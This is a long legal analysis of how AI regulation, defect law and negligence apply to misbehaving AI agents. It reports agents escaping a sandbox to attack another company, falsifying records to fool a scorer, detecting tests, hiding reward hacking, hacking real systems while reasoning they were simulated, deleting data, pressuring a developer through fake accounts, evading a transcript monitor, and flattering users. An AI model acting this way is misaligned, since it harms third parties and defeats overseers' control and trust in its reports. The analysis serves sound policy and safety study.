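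The Hamburg agent that faked its tests of the carbon monoxide alarm may never count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to parts the provider intends to prevent or reduce danger, and it excludes functions that serve only automation or convenience. A developer that sells the agent as a household helper would rely on that exclusion, although a family that has handed its safety checks to the agent would see it as more than a convenience.

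Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, about three weeks after Hugging Face cut the agents off. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is about €1.1 billion.

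If the flour story took place in Europe, the purchasing agent would now have to tell the mill it is an AI, but that duty doesn't require its quotes to be true. Article 5 might, because it bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort someone's decision in a way that causes significant harm. The article doesn't specify whose purpose counts, but according to a recital, the provider need not have intended the harm. The ban also covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting a decision, as well as those with that objective. The mill would still have to persuade an authority that $10,000 is significant harm and that the ban covers ordinary haggling between businesses, which seems doubtful.

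### The exemption for research and testing

Article 55 requires adversarial tests, so EU law pushes developers to run evaluations much like the one OpenAI ran in July. Yet the Act may not apply to the test itself, because the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* excludes research, testing or development on a system or model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. A recital on the same site confirms that the exemption includes research aimed at a product.

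GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so this exemption doesn't cover tests of it. The research model is harder to classify because OpenAI never planned to release it. Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to models that a company keeps for itself, but he argues that it often does. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Companies usually build a model into a larger system before their staff can do much with it. Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

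Pistillo argues that any other reading would be odd, because the Act would cover modest in-house software but not the most capable in-house models. This is a good argument about what the law ought to cover, but his reading of the current law relies heavily on Recital 97, and he dismisses a different recital on the ground that recitals cannot override the articles. He would answer that Recital 97 only explains an article. However, the recital also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is such a process, at least until the agents reach somebody else's data.

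Location also matters, because the provider must put the system into service in the EU or someone must use its output there. Pistillo's argument fails on this condition if the few employees who used the research model all worked in California.

OpenAI might also invoke an exception for models that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its manufacture falls into another category. The AI equivalent of laboratory work would be deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it. Work that makes a company's models more capable would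 count as product development.

By that comparison, the July test doesn't look much like laboratory science. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and conditions did not stay controlled for long. It had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, which would be useful in later products. But Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, since physicists do pure science with enormous machines at CERN. "Scientific research" in the EU's data protection law is also broad enough to include privately funded technological development.

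The Act's testing exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data and check that a system complies. OpenAI set up its test inside a sandbox, and the agents left it. On the Act's wording, a company whose laboratory test gets out by accident may have no duties under the Act, even though it would have them if it had planned to test the system among the public. That is probably the correct reading of the law for the research model, but it leaves a serious gap, because an accidental test has no plan and no informed participants.

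### California's SB 53

SB 53 avoids this uncertainty by expressly covering internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

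A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, or punish employees responsible for managing them if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

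The law largely lets the developer decide what goes in its framework. It doesn't require a sandbox or a particular test, or set a maximum rate of misbehavior. The duty to contain a model is therefore only as strict as the developer's promises, though a large developer can be fined for breaking them. California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI's decision to resume the July test complied with its framework, whether or not the intrusion was a reportable incident.

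A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

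The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm. The fourth is a model that "uses deceptive techniques" on its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This clause of a safety statute describes the model as an agent with a technique, a target and an aim, and the developer as its victim. To apply it, a developer must decide what the model was trying to do, or at least what its behavior was directed at. It is the only one of the four that can work as an early warning, because it doesn't require anyone to have died or lost money.

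California's law also relies on the deceived developer to report the deception. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to inform the Office of Emergency Services. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If a model deceives its developer successfully, the developer doesn't discover the incident and neither deadline begins. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they rarely know what happens inside an AI company.

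Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under that clause if they don't. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year.

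### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion in California

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, said in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Neither reason addresses the deception clause.

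| Critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | A cyberattack without oversight, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
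| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The second row shows that the event was far below the law's threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which is a tenth of the property damage the statute requires, and his request was not a measure of damage.

KQED's account of the deception clause's exclusion is too broad. In AGORA's text, the exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that deception, rather than safety evaluations in general. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could exploit software flaws, not to get them to falsify records. If the exclusion covered any test, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did before release.

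Other parts of the clause fit reasonably well. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents made false entries to fool OpenAI's scorer. The scorer did not check for cheating, so these entries subverted nothing. But the statute refers to a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, which suggests that an attempt is enough. OpenAI could reply that an automatic scorer is part of a test and not a means of controlling or monitoring a model. That reply is weak if its staff would also read the records to find out what the agents had done.

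The last condition is the hardest to meet. The false entries were small trials, and it is hard to see how they alone demonstrated a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To find such a risk, a regulator would have to consider them together with the rest of the episode, in which about 700 agents attacked another company and some experimented with hiding what they did. The statute permits that reading but doesn't clearly require it. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, though for narrower reasons than KQED gave.

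KQED's article appeared a month before OpenAI and METR described the false records, so outsiders could not have made this argument at the time. If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on July 20, the report was due by August 4. The deadline was later if OpenAI found the false entries only while preparing its August account.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that more work remains. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature could close the gap that the intrusion exposed with a small change requiring developers to report when a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computers, whatever the damage.

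New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a possible safety incident. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law closer to California's.

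### Duties that do not depend on the frame

Most of these duties would look the same whether legislators thought of an AI system as a product or as an agent. The maker of a dangerous machine and the employer of a dangerous worker both have to look for foreseeable risks, make sure someone can intervene, keep records and tell the authorities when things go wrong. The Act's deadlines run from when the provider learns of an incident, and would make equal sense whether a machine failed or a worker was dishonest. SB 53's framework and quarterly summaries would also suit either case.

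The two frames differ in what a company must look for. Article 15 follows the product frame and protects the system from outsiders, while the Code's sandboxes follow the agent frame and protect the company from the system. A provider that followed only Article 15 could secure the Lyon agent against hackers without ever checking whether the agent had contacted the former employers.

A legislature could write SB 53's deception clause without agent language by requiring a report whenever a model's record of its own actions is false in a way that would have misled the people monitoring it. A company could apply that rule by comparing two sets of logs, without asking what the model was trying to do. The rule would clearly have covered the 96 transcripts, but it would catch honest errors as well as lies, so it would need a threshold to exclude trivial mistakes.

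## Volkswagen's test-detecting engines and AI models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. Official US tests follow a fixed driving schedule on rollers, so the software could identify them from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

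The cars passed the official tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results from two Volkswagens they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Both cars emitted far more pollution than they had in the laboratory. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

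### What the law calls a defeat device

The Clean Air Act prohibits making or selling a car part if one of its main effects is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" the emission controls and the company knows or should know that people will use it that way. EPA regulations define a defeat device as a control that senses how the car is running and makes the emission system less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include conditions that the official test substantially covers and controls that protect the engine from damage. Manufacturers must disclose controls of this type when they apply for approval.

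A regulator can prove a violation of these rules without proving deceit, but the criminal case required proof of deceit, and prosecutors had plenty. Volkswagen admitted that supervisors realized in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that met the coming American limits and appealed to customers, so they had engineers write software to cheat. In 2014 the company gave existing cars an update that it described as an improvement but that made the software better at recognizing tests.

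In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Under an earlier settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, it had to offer to buy back the cars with two-liter engines, and to pay more if it failed to remove or repair 85 percent of them by mid-2019. German regulators ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars. An American court sentenced one engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years.

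Volkswagen committed the deception and the software was its instrument, much as a computer program is under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, so nobody had to decide whether the cars knew anything. If the flour-buying agent's developer wrote a routine that made the agent quote only real prices during inspections, prosecutors could follow the Volkswagen case closely.

An AI model can behave differently under test without any such routine. It learns from enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and then trains on many artificial tasks. It may learn to tell artificial situations from real ones and to act differently in them, even though no engineer wanted that. The EPA's definition would cover part of this problem, because weaker controls in normal use are just as harmful whoever caused them. But the regulation covers an "element of design" that senses conditions "for the purpose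 of" adjusting the controls, and a learned habit has no such purpose. A legislature that wanted a similar rule for AI would have to define the violation by the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use.

### Models that recognize tests

By 2025 there was good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92.

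Recognizing a test would be harmless if it didn't change behavior. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a relevant experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). They were trying to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and reason about written rules against such actions before doing anything. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

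Schoen and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that part of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions came from models noticing the test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and did so more often after the training than before. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when recognition of the test was added, and more when it was removed. The result is a little like Volkswagen's 2014 update, except that the researchers were looking for the problem and published it.

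Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released the same month. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of automated audit transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehavior increased.

The problem persisted a year later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a section to evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute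 (AISI) both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the evaluation.

### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

Several Claude models made the opposite mistake in 2026 and broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. They were supposed to attack practice targets, and their instructions said they had no internet access. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

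Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first cases on July 30. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents on September 9, covering seven runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

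| Model | What it took the target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then entered a security company's database with credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed the package |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the entire internet | Broke into an outsider's system and stopped when it realized the system was real |
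| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analyzed in depth | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

A defeat device makes a product behave better when it detects a test. At least two of these models behaved badly in the real world while reasoning that they were in a test, as if a car polluted freely whenever its software registered an emissions test. Opus 4.7, however, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission, because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

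Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among critics' complaints that the company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that two faults in the models had contributed: recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

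The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making the internet look more real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

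A human security tester who honestly mistook a live network for a practice one would usually lack the intent that computer-crime laws require. If courts attributed a model's state of mind to its developer, Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation might help Anthropic. The experiments weaken that defense, since the model seems to have explained away evidence that it could interpret correctly in other circumstances. In a person, this would look something like willful blindness. Under the defect frame, a court could skip the question of intent and treat a hacking model as dangerous if it can't reliably tell a practice target from a real company.

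Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. This finding deserves some weight because the company had published unflattering conclusions about the same transcripts. It does not cover a separate incident that AISI reported on August 4, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, which is deception by any ordinary definition.

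### Google's accidental penalty

Volkswagen's engineers designed their cheat, while Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Google's case falls between these two, because its training accidentally made a model less open about what it was doing.

Developers commonly penalize a model in training for reward hacking, such as taking shortcuts. In one small training run, not part of any model Google released, the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

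If the rise of 26 percent reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the model had mostly added silent shortcuts to the ones it still mentioned. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change.

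Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The episode also matters for later lawsuits. METR's quotations from the July agents are useful evidence because those agents wrote down what they were doing, and a developer that trains with this penalty may unknowingly degrade such evidence. Now that Google has published the result, a developer that applies the penalty on purpose would find it harder to call the consequences an accident.

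### Whether passing a test shows due care

A company can pass an official test and still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Similarly, American courts treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a product is not defective, but a jury may still find that it is.

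Passing a test is weaker evidence of honesty if the agent can tell it is being tested. Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent runs 1,000 practice negotiations and the agent never invents a quote. If the agent behaves the same way in use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it invents quotes in less than about 0.3 percent of negotiations. If the agent recognizes 900 of the negotiations as tests and is always honest in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 3 percent. For a bakery that negotiates 50 times a year, that raises the limit from about one invented quote every six or seven years to about three every two years.

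The developer usually won't know how many tests the agent recognized. The developer can count how often the agent mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its behavior. A careful developer would therefore also compare test results with samples from real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did by testing the cars on the road. Europe began to require on-road emissions tests for new car models in 2017.

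Bad test results are also hard to interpret. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30 percent is. That is a fair scientific position, but it could be too convenient for a developer in court. A developer shouldn't be able to rely on good results as proof of safety and dismiss bad ones because the model knew it was in a test, unless the developer can show why recognizing the test would affect only the bad results.

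Outside experts are also unsure what current tests prove. The risk analyst Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the benchmarks. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident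 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This distinction matters in a negligence case. If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, its good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. A developer that relied on that record to release the successor would have little evidence of care, however many tests the earlier model had passed.

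Tests can also mislead a developer choosing between designs. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the second without some early training tasks meant to teach a model to respect boundaries. Some of these tasks, for example, were impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the range seen between earlier runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

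A plaintiff could present the first version as a reasonable alternative design, since Anthropic had already built it. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had little evidence at the time that the tasks helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The two versions also behaved similarly, so the plaintiff would struggle to prove that the first would have stayed out of the repository. A later experiment with a broader set of such tasks helps the plaintiff more. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the experimental model averaged 2.8 and the released one 4.1. The experiment shows that a better design was possible, but not that Anthropic should have known this when it released Mythos 5.

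### Whether deception is a foreseeable risk

Negligence requires that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, developers can no longer call deception by a capable model unforeseeable, because they test for it, publish the rates they find, and list evaluation awareness among the reasons their tests may be wrong.

Anthropic's position on the four incidents shows how this could work in court. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It could therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the attacks. But it also writes that the incidents were not a new kind of failure. Its earlier system cards had described a model that rationalized price-fixing and another that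 searched for users' credentials. Courts generally hold a defendant responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm even if its extent was surprising, so the second statement would probably hurt Anthropic more than the first would help.

A foreseeable risk alone does not make a company liable. Under the Learned Hand test, the plaintiff must also identify a precaution that was worth its cost. In these incidents, an obvious precaution was to check that the test environment had no internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It could try to blame the company that built them, but a developer that switches off a model's safeguards has good reason to do its own check that the environment is isolated.

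Relying heavily on a company's own publications would also penalize candor. A developer that studies deception and reports what it finds gives plaintiffs their best evidence, while a rival that never studies it can claim ignorance. Courts can reduce this problem by holding every developer to what the field knows, as they do with manufacturers, so no developer could excuse itself by saying it didn't know of Anthropic's or Google's results. American evidence law also bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness. But many courts don't extend that protection to reports analyzing what went wrong, so a jury might well see Anthropic's admission about the missing training tasks.

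### Testing a model like an employee under suspicion

A manufacturer tests a product on the assumption that it has no interest in the result. An employer who suspects a bookkeeper of theft, by contrast, looks into her past, has someone else check the books, and watches what she does from day to day. He puts little trust in how she behaves when she knows she is being audited. If he learns of a dangerous tendency and keeps her in the job without precautions, he may be liable for negligent retention. A developer could take the same approach without anyone deciding that its model is a person.

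A model's background is its training, which the developer can examine far more closely than an employer can examine anyone's career. Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 and found that in about 0.025 percent of episodes the model had justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The surroundings were in fact simulated, and a reviewer might have dismissed the episodes for that reason. But an employer would probably ask more questions about a job applicant who stole whenever he thought the money was fake.

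When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is in tension with the finding that the model concealed nothing, although being less open in a later interview is different from hiding evidence during the event. The researchers also found weak signs inside the model that its statements did not match its internal state. Federal law bars most private employers from giving their staff lie-detector tests, partly because the tests are unreliable. No such law protects a model, but a court should be about as cautious with the results of tests on one.

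Developers can also put the same model back in the same situation many times, which an employer cannot do with an employee. The internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, which would count strongly in a human employee's favor. But when Anthropic reran the situation, the model continued the attack in most runs.

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A supervisor who reads an employee's explanation before checking the accounts can make the same mistake. Explanations are still useful, since the same system would probably have missed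 the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it caused. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and they caught this behavior reliably in its tests.

**Outside audits.** Volkswagen's plea agreement required it to accept an independent monitor for three years. Auditors of AI companies mostly work on terms the companies have agreed to. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors.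 For the four hacking incidents, Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

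## Taking AI systems out of use: recalls, withdrawals and court orders

When audits and tests miss a dangerous fault, someone has to take the system out of use. American law has a detailed procedure for doing this with cars, including self-driving ones, but none for chatbots or AI agents, so companies, officials and judges have to make do with other powers.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In the fall of 2025, some robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, stopped for school buses and then drove past while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

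In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and, in Waymo's words, "then reasoned that it should proceed".

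Waymo filed the behavior as a defect, though the same description could also describe a human driver's mistake. The behavior also led to 12 citations, so the law treated it both as a product fault and as bad driving, without anyone having to decide whether the cars really reason.

Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the owners. If the carmaker does not act, the transportation secretary can order a recall, but only after giving the company a chance to argue that there is no defect. A question from the regulator is often enough to prompt a recall. Before Waymo filed one, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a software fix and whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix".

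The definition of a defect is broad. In a bulletin on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) counts software as vehicle equipment. A part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, and the agency doesn't have to explain why. If the agency knows the cause of a hazard, it can find a software defect before any failure has happened. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk to safety, but when the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries is enough to meet this requirement.

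This standard would suit AI models well. Nobody could trace the flour agent's invented quote to a line of code, but a regulator could count how often the agent invents quotes and compare that rate with other agents'. Defect law usually compares a product with similar ones. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on a recall, but a car that drives better than most people can still be defective.

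Carmakers must repair or replace a defective car for free, or refund its price less depreciation. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and finished updating them on November 17, 2025, before it decided on the recall on December 2 and filed the report on December 10. The recall therefore led to no further changes to the cars, but it put the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

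Waymo has also restricted its cars while working on a fix. In May 2026, after seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, it limited freeway driving. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25 with new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In another recall that year, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. NHTSA (2026) accepted the interim measures but told the company to amend its report to describe the permanent remedy. The developer of the purchasing agent could likewise disable the agent's ability to negotiate and let it keep placing orders.

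### Whether the update worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's school bus fix and wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, this is not a finding that the fix failed. The public version does not show the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

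The timing of the incidents is limited evidence of whether the update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year after it. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, since Waymo's fleet may have grown and schools close for the summer.

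The later incidents may also have different causes. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from January 12. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Because the software had stopped the car and requested help, better training for the assistants might do more good than another software update.

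None of this would appear in official recall statistics. Manufacturers report their progress every quarter for two years, and NHTSA publishes the share of vehicles repaired. Waymo had repaired all of the recalled vehicles before it filed. If a remedy is inadequate, the U.S. Code lets the transportation secretary hold a hearing and order the company to do more. The company may also owe the vehicle's owner a replacement or refund, but that doesn't help Waymo's passengers, who only buy rides in cars that Waymo owns.

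Investigators could study these incidents partly because the school bus in Austin had cameras that record cars passing its stop arm. No similar device detects an invented quote. If the purchasing agent's developer released a patch and flour mills stopped complaining, the agent might have become either honest or better at lying.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

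OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

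OpenAI's rollback of the ChatGPT update took days, while the Waymo recall took more than two months from the first known incident to the filing. But OpenAI alone decided that the behavior was a fault, chose the remedy and judged whether it had worked. It did not have to report to a regulator, and nobody was responsible for checking the restored version. That version may have had a milder form of the same problem. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, says ChatGPT encouraged his delusions in March 2025, before the update came out.

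No American agency had clear authority to order the rollback:

- **NHTSA** regulates only vehicles and their equipment.
- **The Consumer Product Safety Commission** can order recalls of dangerous consumer products, but the statute defines a product as an "article", and a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers may not be one.
- **The Food and Drug Administration** can order recalls of medical devices. What counts as a device depends largely on what the maker intends it for, and OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a treatment.
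- **The Federal Trade Commission** comes closest, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries.

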